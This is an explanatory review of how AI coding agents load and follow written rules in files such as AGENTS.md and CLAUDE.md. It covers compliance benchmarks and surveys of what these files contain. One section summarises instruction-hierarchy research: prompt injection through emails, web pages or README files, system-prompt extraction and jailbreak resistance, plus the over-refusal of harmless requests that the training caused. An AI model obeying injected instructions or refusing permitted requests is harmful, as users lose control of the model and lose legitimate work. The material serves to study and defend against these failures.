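# How reliably AI coding assistants follow rules written into their prompts

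## How a written rule reaches a coding model

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Many now work through a task on their own, reading a project's files, editing them, running commands and stopping when the task appears finished. Developers steer them partly through standing rules, such as "use two-space indentation" or "add a test for every changed function", which they write once and expect to hold in every later session. Whether a rule has any effect depends first on whether it reached the model, when it did, and what other text was next to it.

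### Model, harness and agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets text from a language model. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into words. The model cannot open a file or run a command on its own. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that should shape its output has to be in the text of the current call.

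In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents. They define the harness as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that runs the model, its tools, its safety controls and the code that assembles its prompt. Harnesses range from roughly 100 lines of code in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, to about a million in the largest commercial ones.

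A coding agent is a model and a harness working in a loop. The harness sends the prompt, and the model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for example to list a folder or run a test suite. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. In this basic loop, the work stops when the model returns a closing message, so an agent can finish a task with a rule still unmet.

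### What the context contains

The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. In Codex, by Bolin's account, it starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools, and OpenAI's built-in instructions specific to the model. It then has a description of what the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the text of any rules files, a note on the current folder, and the developer's request. As the agent works, file contents and command output are added after the request.

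Each message carries a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. OpenAI ranks the roles, from high to low, as system, developer, user and assistant. Text from rules files enters as user text, so it has the same rank as the user's request.

When a session nears the context's maximum size, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the accumulated text with something shorter, and a rule can get lost in the process. Anthropic tells users that its coding agent, Claude Code, re-reads the project's main rules file from disk after compaction and inserts it again. Rules from subfolders return only when the agent next accesses a relevant file, and an instruction that the developer only typed into the chat may disappear.

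### Rules files and the spread of AGENTS.md

A rules file is a text file of standing instructions meant for the agent's context. At first, each tool had its own format. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 922 files named CLAUDE.md, 694 named AGENTS.md and 687 named copilot-instructions.md, the format of GitHub's assistant Copilot, across 1,925 repositories (project folders with their recorded history) to which coding agents had contributed. AGENTS.md is an attempt at a single format for all tools. Accounts of its origin differ. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Instruction Files*, says OpenAI released it in August 2025, while PwC's *Project Instructions (AGENTS.md)* credits the Amp team at the software company Sourcegraph, working with OpenAI and Google, a month earlier. GitHub announced support that August in *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*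 (2025), and by Vaughan's account a foundation under the Linux Foundation took over the format late in the year. Anthropic was the last of the large vendors to support it. In June 2026 its *How Claude remembers your project* still said that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, but by November Claude Code did read it if the project had no CLAUDE.md.

### One rule on its way into the context

Suppose a team puts the line "Add a test for every changed function" into an AGENTS.md file at the top of its repository, and a developer starts Codex in the subfolder `services/payments`. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first looks for a personal rules file in the developer's home directory. It then checks each folder from the top of the project down to `services/payments`, taking at most one rules file from each. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them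 once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a limit the developer can raise. The files closest to the code in `services/payments` are added last, so they are the most likely to be left out.

According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, each instruction file becomes a message with the user role, placed near the top of the conversation, before the developer's request. The message has a heading that names the file's folder, and the instructions sit between a pair of tags.

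The developer now types that discounts are missing from the invoice total. The model outputs a request for the invoice code, and the harness adds the file to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it. The team's sentence about tests affects this sequence only as part of the text from which the model generates its output. No software checks whether the rule is followed.

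A team's rule can also overlap with instructions from other sources. The starter prompt that OpenAI recommends for its Codex models tells the model to "add tests when behavior shifts". So an agent may have an instruction about tests in its context even if the team's AGENTS.md never mentions them, and an experiment that removes the team's rule about tests does not necessarily remove every request for a test.

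### Loaded at the start, on touch, or by choice

Codex collects its rules once per run, so an edit to AGENTS.md during a session takes effect only in the next one. Claude Code also loads rules at launch, from the working folder and every folder above it. Cursor's *Rules* explains that users of Cursor, an AI code editor, can set a rule to apply to every chat.

Other rules load only when the agent works on the relevant part of the project. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder once the agent reads, writes or edits another file there. Cursor can attach a rule when a file matching a given pattern enters the context, and GitHub offers the same for Copilot's command-line agent. This saves space in the context, but a rule may not load when it is needed. If the team keeps its test rule in `tests/`, where it seems to belong, Claude Code loads it only after the agent opens a file there. An agent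 that fixes the invoice code without opening that folder never receives the rule, which would have told it to go there.

The remaining option is to let the model decide whether to read a rule. Cursor can show the model a one-line description of a rule and let it fetch the full text if the description seems relevant. OpenAI's *Customization* describes a similar process for Codex's "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular workflows. A rules file can also tell the agent to read another file. Anthropic warns that when CLAUDE.md tells the model to read AGENTS.md, the model gets the contents only if it decides to open the file. Putting an import sign before the file name avoids this problem, because the harness then copies the text in.

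Some informal evidence suggests that agents often skip rules they are told to read. In Laravel's *Semantic memory or just Markdown?*, a developer on that web framework describes a tool that stored rules in a folder and told agents to read the relevant ones before planning or editing. Agents, especially those using smaller models, did so inconsistently, and rewording the instruction did not help. The developer thinks this was because agents had to judge which rules were relevant before seeing any of them. The testing was exploratory, without published counts. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists unexplained references to other files among six common mistakes, but this item came from practitioners' articles and was not tested on agents.

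When two loaded rules conflict, which one takes precedence depends on the tool. In Codex, the file nearest the working folder takes precedence because it comes later in the prompt. Cursor gives precedence to earlier sources, ranking team rules above project rules and project rules above personal ones. On its website, GitHub ranks personal instructions above a repository's, but it defines no general order for its command-line agent. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily. In all of these cases, both rules are in the context, so a ranking works only as far as the model applies it.

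But the harness resolves some conflicts before the prompt reaches the model. Under Claude Code's default settings, if a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, AGENTS.md no longer loads in that developer's sessions, so the model never receives the team's test rule.

### Three readings of the test rule

A rule can reach the model intact and still be open to interpretation. "Add a test for every changed function" most literally means that the agent should create or extend a test file. An agent might instead take it to mean that the change should be tested, and run the existing tests. A strict reader would want a test that fails without the change, because a test that passes either way gives no evidence that the change works. OpenAI's *Best practices* treats the first two as different requests, listing writing or updating tests separately from running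 the right test suites.

In the earlier invoice repair, the old function ignored discounts and the new one subtracts them. An agent could run the project's existing tests, see them pass and stop. The test run would appear only in the trajectory, the full record of what the agent read, ran and wrote, and not in the finished code.

The agent could add a test that computes the total of an invoice with no discount. A reviewer or a simple program will find the new test among the changed files, but the test passes on the old code too. A test with a 10% discount on €200 expects €180, so it fails on the old code, which returns €200. The two tests look much alike, so someone has to run them against the old code to tell them apart.

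The strict reading has a gap too, because when an agent tidies a function without changing its behaviour, no test of that behaviour can fail before the edit and pass after it. Any reading based only on the finished code also misses some of what the agent did. The final files don't show whether the agent wrote a temporary test, used it and deleted it, or whether it wrote a test before making the repair.

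A compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which agents followed a rule, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers read the rule. The agent that ran the existing tests and stopped counts as following the rule in one study and breaking it in another.

### Rule, habit and automatic check

A model may add tests to a bug fix out of habit from training, without being told to, so a test in the finished code does not prove that a rule requiring tests had any effect. Comparing the same model and harness on the same task with and without the rule can separate the rule's effect from the habit. Training can also teach a model to follow rules files in general, as OpenAI claims for Codex, but the file still has to supply the particular rule.

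An automatic check is a program outside the model that tests whether a rule was followed. It may be a linter, which scans code for violations of set conventions, or a hook, a command that runs at a fixed moment, such as before each commit (a saved set of changes). It may also be a continuous-integration job, which runs on a server for every proposed change. The team could write a hook that rejects any commit that changes code but no test file. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen at a specific point, since they apply "regardless of what Claude decides to do". But a check enforces only the interpretation of the rule that someone programmed into it, so the team's hook would accept the invoice test with no discount.

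### What the vendors promise

None of the four vendors promises that its agent will follow a written rule. OpenAI comes closest, saying that the model "has been trained to closely adhere to these instructions", but it doesn't say how often the model does so. OpenAI also advises teams to pair AGENTS.md with hooks, linters and type checkers that enforce the rules in the file.

Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance, especially for vague or conflicting instructions". It advises developers to write rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes", and to keep each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. Cursor suggests a limit of 500 lines per rule. Since the two limits differ so much, they seem to be rules of thumb more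 than measured thresholds.

GitHub says Copilot may not follow custom instructions in the same way every time because AI is non-deterministic. Cursor lets administrators "enforce" a team rule, but this only prevents team members from switching it off, and Cursor adds that "AI guidance should not be your only security control".

In a 2026 thread on Cursor's own forum, *Rules in settings are often ignored*, a user reported that the agent kept writing documentation files after being told to explain things in chat and not to write documentation. The reply called this "a known limitation" and said that models may ignore constraints, especially negative ones. It suggested keeping chats shorter and wording the rule positively, with a reason.

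## Why a rule in the prompt influences the model but does not bind it

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the text in its context, and software picks one using those probabilities. A rule such as "Add a test for every changed function" is part of that text. It makes some continuations more likely, such as a request to open the test folder, and others less likely, such as a closing message right after the code is changed, but it doesn't make any of them impossible.

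The influence that a rule in the prompt has on the model's output is called conditioning. Enforcement means a program rejects any output that breaks the rule, however probable that output was. Harnesses enforce a few limits, such as which folders an agent may write to, but they don't enforce plain-language rules.

McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Without the rule, the agent never wrote that comment in 1,669 functions. With the rule, it often added the comment but still omitted it from some functions. Nothing alerts a developer when this happens. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave GPT-5-mini eight rules for a single answer, and the answer broke four of them without producing an error.

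### The arithmetic of many rules

Suppose that n rules apply to a task and that the agent follows each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all of them is p^n. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, the agent has a compliance rate of 95%, or 19 rules followed per task on average, but it follows all 20 in only about 36% of tasks. The 36% is its strict pass rate, the share of runs that meet every requirement. To raise that rate to 90%, the agent would need a p of about 0.995.

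In this formula, n is the number of times a rule applies, not the number of lines in the file. A rule about database changes adds nothing to n when the task involves no database, while a rule about every changed function adds one for each function the agent changes.

Independence is only an approximation, and correlation between failures can change the strict pass rate substantially. If the agent follows each of twenty rules 95% of the time, the rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 95%. It is 95% if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, and 0 if every run breaks exactly one rule. The rate rises above the 36% expected under independence when rules share a cause of failure, such as a rules file that never loaded. It falls below 36% when following one rule makes breaking another more likely, as might happen with a rule that demands full documentation and another that demands short files.

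*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured these correlations by giving 15 models prompts for short texts with one to twelve rules and using programs to check every rule. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The highest values were around 0.5, for pairs of rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves counting sentences. For compatible rules, p^n is therefore a reasonable guide, though it slightly underestimates how often a model follows all of them.

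The formula is much less accurate if p is an average over very different cases. With eight rules, Vasileva's models followed 41% of individual rules and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas the formula gives 0.41^8, which is below 0.1%. Most of that gap probably comes from mixing strong and weak models, and easy and hard prompts. If p is 0.7 for half of all runs and 0.1 for the other half, the average is 0.4. The runs then follow all eight rules 2.9% of the time, almost entirely because of the better half, while 0.4^8 gives 0.07%. So a team can't expect to predict its own agent's results by putting a published average into the formula.

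### Each rule gets less reliable as others join it

The formula also treats p as fixed, but p falls as n grows. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models small Python problems with one to six style rules and tried to predict the strict pass rate for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they multiplied the success rates of rules tested alone, the prediction for six rules missed by 31 percentage points on average. When they multiplied the success rates of rules tested alongside the other five, it missed by one point. Failures were therefore close to independent, but the models followed each rule less reliably when the other rules were present.

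One rule in that study limited the length of each line of code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside five others. One of the five required a licence notice in the code, and long lines in that notice may partly explain the drop, though Harada and colleagues leave the cause open. The share of programs that passed their tests barely changed as rules accumulated, so a team that watched only its test results would have missed the decline.

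The same thing happens with newer models. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five of them to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
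| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 met all 40 rules in 24% of essays, but would have done so in about 77% if it had been as reliable per rule as it was with ten. The comparison understates the drop in reliability, because Eliav put the same five hard rules into every prompt and filled the rest with simpler ones.

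When a prompt contains many rules, models so rarely follow all of them that the share they follow is a more informative measure. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this literature and describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with up to 500 rules, each requiring a given word in a business report. With all 500 rules, the best of 20 models followed 68%. Kutomanov's own experiment used rules that swap one word for another in meaningless text, so that the rules were equally hard and didn't interfere with each other. GPT-4o mini kept 95% of its replacements correct up to about 37 rules. Its accuracy fell beyond that point even though the rules didn't conflict, so conflict between rules can't be the whole explanation.

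Researchers disagree about how much conflict between rules adds to failures. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate as rules are added and that choosing a different mix of rules would not help. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the failures mainly to interference between rules. As they went from one randomly chosen rule to twenty, compliance fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Of 231 pairs of rules, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together, such as valid JSON (a strict data format) with headings in it. About 12% of the rest failed together more often than their separate failure rates predicted. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also identify tension between instructions as an important factor.

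Much of this disagreement comes from how the rules were chosen. Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations before testing, while Anand and Chattaraj deliberately did not, because real prompts aren't screened that way. Rules files that grow one line at a time aren't either, so I expect them to be closer to Anand and Chattaraj's random sets.

None of these percentages carries over directly to coding rules. Many of Vasileva's rules are deliberately hard, and the results also depend on the task. With twenty rules, GPT-5-mini followed 20% when it gave advice and 44% when it wrote code. *AGENTIF* (2025) comes closer to practice because it collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 rules each. According to Kutomanov, the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely.

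### Why a particular rule fails

Counts alone don't show why an agent dropped one rule and kept another. Researchers and vendors have proposed several causes, and each would produce a different pattern of failures.

The immediate request may override a rule. The request describes the job and the rule adds to it, so agents are likely to drop rules more often when the job is hard, especially rules that call for work after the main job is done. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving increasingly difficult problems. Compliance fell by 2 to 21%, and by up to 50% for requirements at the end of the answer. A rule to write a test after a repair resembles those late requirements, although the models in that experiment were not writing code. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) saw agents doing office work let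 a plausible request override a standing policy.

Habits from training can also work against a rule. If they do, how well a model follows a rule should depend on how often it would break the rule without being told. Vasileva's results fit this: models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, but avoided a forbidden letter, which comes up constantly in ordinary English, only 47% of the time. (Spelling rules are also hard because models process tokens instead of letters.) The reply on Cursor's forum said that models are especially likely to ignore negative rules. That claim looks too broad, since prohibitions hardly suffered in Mittal's experiment either. A ban is probably hard to keep when the task or the model's habits call for the banned thing.

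If the problem is instead that a rule is ambiguous, the model may give it plenty of weight and still settle on a reading that the team did not intend. Concrete wording should then help a lot, and a more capable model should help less. Most of the benchmarks above use only rules that a program can check, so they don't measure how often agents misread a rule like "keep functions small". Small changes in wording matter even for precise rules. Kutomanov cites a test by Dong and colleagues that gave a model credit only if it solved all of several close variants of a task. Scores fell by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by as much as 62% for others.

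A long context can dilute a rule's influence. Language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. The weights add up to one, so more text leaves a smaller average share for each token. A model can still put a large weight on a single line, so the theory predicts a gradual loss of influence rather than a fixed limit. The rule's position may also matter. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

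In those experiments, though, a question directs the model to the passage. A rule has to stay in force throughout a task, as McMillan points out, with no question to bring it up. Results for rules themselves are mixed:

- Vasileva found almost no relation between a rule's position in the list and compliance.
- In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later rules more often, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not share that pattern.
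- Eliav moved the whole set of rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance at 160 rules rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- McMillan could not detect any effect of file length or position in Claude Code.

Eliav also tested how well the same models recalled facts from long texts. Recall was nearly perfect up to about 64,000 tokens and fell sharply for some models as they approached their limits. Dilution therefore seems more likely to be a problem late in a long session than in a rules file of a few hundred lines.

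When the harness compacts a long session into a summary, any rule the summary omits stops influencing the model. Compliance will probably drop suddenly at that point, mainly for rules that the developer typed only into the chat. The summary will probably lose exact details, such as thresholds, before it loses the general idea of a rule.

The evidence on long sessions does not isolate the effect of summarizing the conversation. Panavas and colleagues report that agents lose rule details over long tasks, but causes other than summarization could produce the same result. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark Kutomanov describes, compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. The requirements had been in the input all along, so compliance can fall in a long session even when nothing has been summarized.

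### Ranking instructions by their source

When instructions from two sources conflict, the model needs a way to choose between them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the application's developer, so an email or a web page could take control of an agent. They proposed ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

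Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking through examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread the parts over messages of different rank. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

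The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message without the training worked far less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

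This is still conditioning: the training makes the model's probabilities respond more strongly to the role attached to a message.

The ranking is also of limited help to a coding team, because a rules file has the same rank as the request it may conflict with. If the agent opens the file with a tool, the text arrives as tool output, and Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore any instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools. Vendors presumably train coding agents differently, since these agents are meant to follow rules files.

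A later proposal, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranks instructions in five levels and places a user's standing configuration above the user's current message. If rules files had that rank, the team's test rule would override a one-time request to skip the tests, which may not be what the developer wants.

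Models differ widely in how well they follow the ranking. In *IH-Benchmark*, a study for the security firm HiddenLayer, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over conflicting text in tool output 69.6% of the time. The coding scenarios hid the conflicting instruction in a project's README file, which an agent has good reason to open.

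Compliance also varied with the type of rule. Models obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time, even though it came from the system message. Compliance with system rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when a few added sentences told the model to reject attempts to override the rule. However, users in these tests were trying to get the model to break the rule, which is unusual in a coding team.

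Models find it much harder to follow instructions ranked at many priority levels than at two. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI report that GPT-5 scored above 99% on tests with two levels, such as attempts to extract the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested models on instructions with up to 12 levels, with each instruction's priority labelled in the text. Half of the tasks were small Python problems with conflicting style rules. To pass, a model had to write working code that followed the higher-priority rule in every conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest over all tasks, with 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. On the coding tasks, accuracy fell as levels and conflicts increased, even though the number of rules the code had to follow stayed the same.

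The score is low partly because of the p^n effect: a model must get every winning rule right to pass a task. The coding tasks had about six winning rules each, and GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting. A model that got each rule right about 92% of the time would have the same score. Few projects have twelve ranks of instruction, but a project with a system prompt, personal rules, team rules, folder rules and a request already has five sources.

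### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is a good case that these failures will shrink. In IH-Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool output, and GPT-5.4 upheld the system message 98.3% of the time. Vasileva found that a model's strict pass rate first fell below half at two rules for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, that number rose from two for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to six for Claude 4.7 Opus. All the models in these tests date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what the newest ones can do.

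More reasoning also helps. GPT-5.4 passed only 15.5% of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks with reasoning switched off. Training aimed at the problem helps somewhat too. Kutomanov reports that rewarding Llama 4 Maverick for meeting every requirement on a checklist raised its score by 6.7 points.

Fixes that leave the model unchanged have helped less. In Vasileva's tests, asking the model for a plan first made no difference, and letting it check and revise its answer got it to follow at most about one more rule. Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite the list of rules into a tidier one, which raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini but had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

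Training can make an agent more likely to follow each rule, but longer tasks can cancel out the gain. Raising the chance of following each rule from 95% to 99% lifts the chance of following all twenty from 36% to 82%. But developers also give better agents longer tasks, in which the rules apply more often. At 99%, an agent that has to apply its rules on 100 occasions follows them every time in only about 37% of tasks, roughly the same rate as the weaker agent with twenty rules.

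## What developers put in their rules files

Developers decide how many rules an agent has to follow at once and how precise those rules are. Several research groups have collected rules files from public GitHub repositories and sorted the contents by topic. These studies show what developers ask agents to do, but not whether agents do it, because the files contain only the instructions.

### How common the files are

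Estimates of how common rules files are vary with the projects researchers count. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, looked at 32,564 repositories of established projects that had several contributors and dated from before 2024. In February 2026, 2,853 of them (about 9%) contained some configuration for an AI coding tool. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of popular and active projects, found rules files in a quarter of them. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories in which coding agents had already proposed changes. They found rules files in 66% of the more popular half and 50% of the rest.

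Galster and colleagues distinguished eight ways to configure an agent. Of the 2,853 repositories they studied, 2,586 had a rules file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and only 42 had hooks. Most teams that configure an agent therefore rely on written rules, although vendors advise backing them with hooks. Many of these projects probably also run linters and tests on a server, but the study did not count these checks.

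### The topics

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues randomly sampled 332 of their 2,303 files. Two people independently marked which of 16 topics each file covered. They agreed on 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. The table shows some of the results.

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
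| Development process, such as commits and reviews | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Debugging | 25.3% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

A file counts as covering a topic if it has any instruction about that topic, so one line on security counts as much as a full section.

Two studies of Cursor rules measured content differently. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) labeled the rules of 401 repositories line by line, 30 by hand and the rest with a language model. It found security guidance in 34% of the repositories and performance guidance in 43%, two to three times the shares in the table. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies counted. *Beyond the Prompt* counted a repository if even one line in any of its rule files covered the topic, and the repositories had nearly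 five rule files each on average. Only 2% of all lines were about security, and 3% were about performance.

*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older format. The researchers sorted passages from 65 rule files by topic by hand, including a few files in the newer format, and counted passages instead of files. Code quality and engineering practices made up 30% of the passages, project structure and configuration 18%, and security 4%. The repositories in this study were mostly small, and 68.5% had a single contributor, while Jiang and Nam's averaged about 7,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Security is a small part of the text in both studies.

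Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers give agents few guardrails for security and performance. That may be right, but a team might also leave security to scanners and reviewers. Some existing security rules would make little difference because they name no action, such as "Security best practices are followed", which Sun and colleagues quote. A rule like "Use parameterized queries, never concatenate SQL", from another study's collection, gives the agent a specific action.

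### What the files ask for on testing

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues defined the testing category as procedures and commands for running automated tests, so the figure of 75.9% does not mean that three quarters of the files ask for new tests. One of their examples, from a project called Compass, gives the command for each group of tests, with its usual running time and a warning never to cancel it. The file also advises writing tests that use the page as a user would, without relying on the code's internals. An agent could follow all of these instructions and still fix a bug without adding a test.

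Some files do contain rules like the one in the invoice example. A commit to the onboarding-service project added "Write tests for every change" and, on the next line, "Run tests before committing". That team evidently treats writing tests and running them as separate requests.

Rules files mention tests more often than they explain how to test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) counted about 44,000 copilot-instructions.md files on GitHub in October 2025. About 27,000 of them mentioned tests, but only 7,000 mentioned mocks, which replace real parts of a program during a test. Most files therefore leave the agent to decide when a mock is acceptable. In the invoice repair, a test that mocked the discount calculation could pass while the real calculation was still wrong.

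### Rules, descriptions and reasons

Much of a rules file describes the project rather than giving instructions. In Jiang and Nam's sample, 35% of lines were about the project itself, such as its technologies or the contents of a folder. General guidelines made up another 33%, code conventions 15%, and directions about the model's own behaviour, such as when to ask a question, 8%. An agent can't follow or break a description, so the length of a file is a poor guide to the number of rules in it.

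Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, counted 7,310 rules in 325 files from 83 projects built with Cursor or one of four similar editors. They defined a rule as the smallest piece of text that made sense as an instruction by itself. The count is generous, since it includes statements such as a list of the project's technologies. Thirty-nine projects had at least 50 rules and three had more than 400, though only some of a project's rules apply to any one task.

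Few of the rules are easy to check. Cai and colleagues searched 1,244 rules that developers had added or reworded for ones that a simple script could test without error. Only 275, or 22%, qualified. The filter was strict, because three language models all had to classify a rule as testable, and a more elaborate program could check more. But a rule such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", which Jiang and Nam quote, needs someone to judge what counts as a separate concern. Studies that measure compliance with simple scripts therefore cover a minority of what developers ask for.

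Developers also usually don't explain their rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites the census as finding that 74% of directives give no reason. A reason can clarify what a rule means. If the team's test rule ended with "so that a fixed bug cannot come back unnoticed", it would be clear that the test has to fail on the old code.

### What practitioners call important

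Cai and colleagues also asked developers to rate 25 kinds of rule from 1 to 5. They reached 2,140 people who had committed changes to rule files and got 99 usable responses. Rules about system architecture (how the main parts of the software fit together) had the highest average rating, 4.25, but made up only 2.7% of the rules in the repositories. Workflow conventions, such as steps before a commit, were the most common kind at 9.3%, but their rating was in the lowest quarter.

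Cai and colleagues describe this as a contrast between developers' priorities and what their files contain. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks:

- A few sentences can describe an architecture, while a workflow needs a separate rule for each step, so the number of rules says little about their importance.
- The average ratings ran only from 3.61 to 4.25, and no kind of rule deviated from the overall trend by a statistically significant amount.
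- The people who answered were not necessarily the ones who wrote the files. Half of the 83 projects had a single contributor, and most had fewer than 50 commits.
- System architecture is a narrow category. Together with technology choices, design principles and design references, it accounts for 18.6% of the rules.

The table above also shows architecture in 68% of files, though developers more often describe the system than write rules that an agent could break.

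### How the files grow

When Cai and colleagues asked developers how they create their rules, allowing several answers, 72% said they have an AI generate them and then refine the result. Nearly half said they add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake. Rules added this way are probably harder to follow than a random selection, since each one goes against something the model tends to do.

Commit histories suggest a smaller role for corrections than the survey does. Asked why they change existing files, 78% of respondents named correcting AI errors, but only 32 of the 504 changes with an identifiable reason, about 6%, were corrections. More than half of the changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a new rule instead of rewording an old one. The survey and commit figures aren't directly comparable, because respondents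 could name several reasons but each change was assigned only one. Cai and colleagues also excluded changes whose reason was unclear from the commit, which could undercount corrections if developers seldom record that an agent made a mistake.

Additions outnumber deletions in other samples too. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 100 commits that changed an existing rules file. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 revised them, and at most 19 removed any. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of the files in their sample had changed in more than one commit. In Sun and colleagues' sample, which has many small personal projects, 67% of files never changed after creation. When teams maintain their files, the number of rules tends to rise, and agents become less likely to follow all of them.

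### Common defects

dos Santos and colleagues looked for their six common mistakes in the rules files of 100 popular projects. They call these mistakes "configuration smells", after the programmers' term for signs that something may be wrong. Simple thresholds identified two of them. A language model flagged the other four, and one of the researchers then removed the false alarms. The table gives the counts that remained, which are lower for those four than the study's headline figures.

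| Smell | Meaning | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter can enforce | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Includes instructions that only rare tasks need | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Has not changed since its creation | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains instructions that contradict each other | 16 |
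| Blind reference | Points to another document without explaining it | 14 |

The rules file in Google's adk-python, a toolkit for building agents, was a typical case of lint leakage. It asked for two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters, and the maintainers later moved that section into a separate skill. The longest file, from javascript-obfuscator, had 1,477 lines, including a 22-line list of product features.

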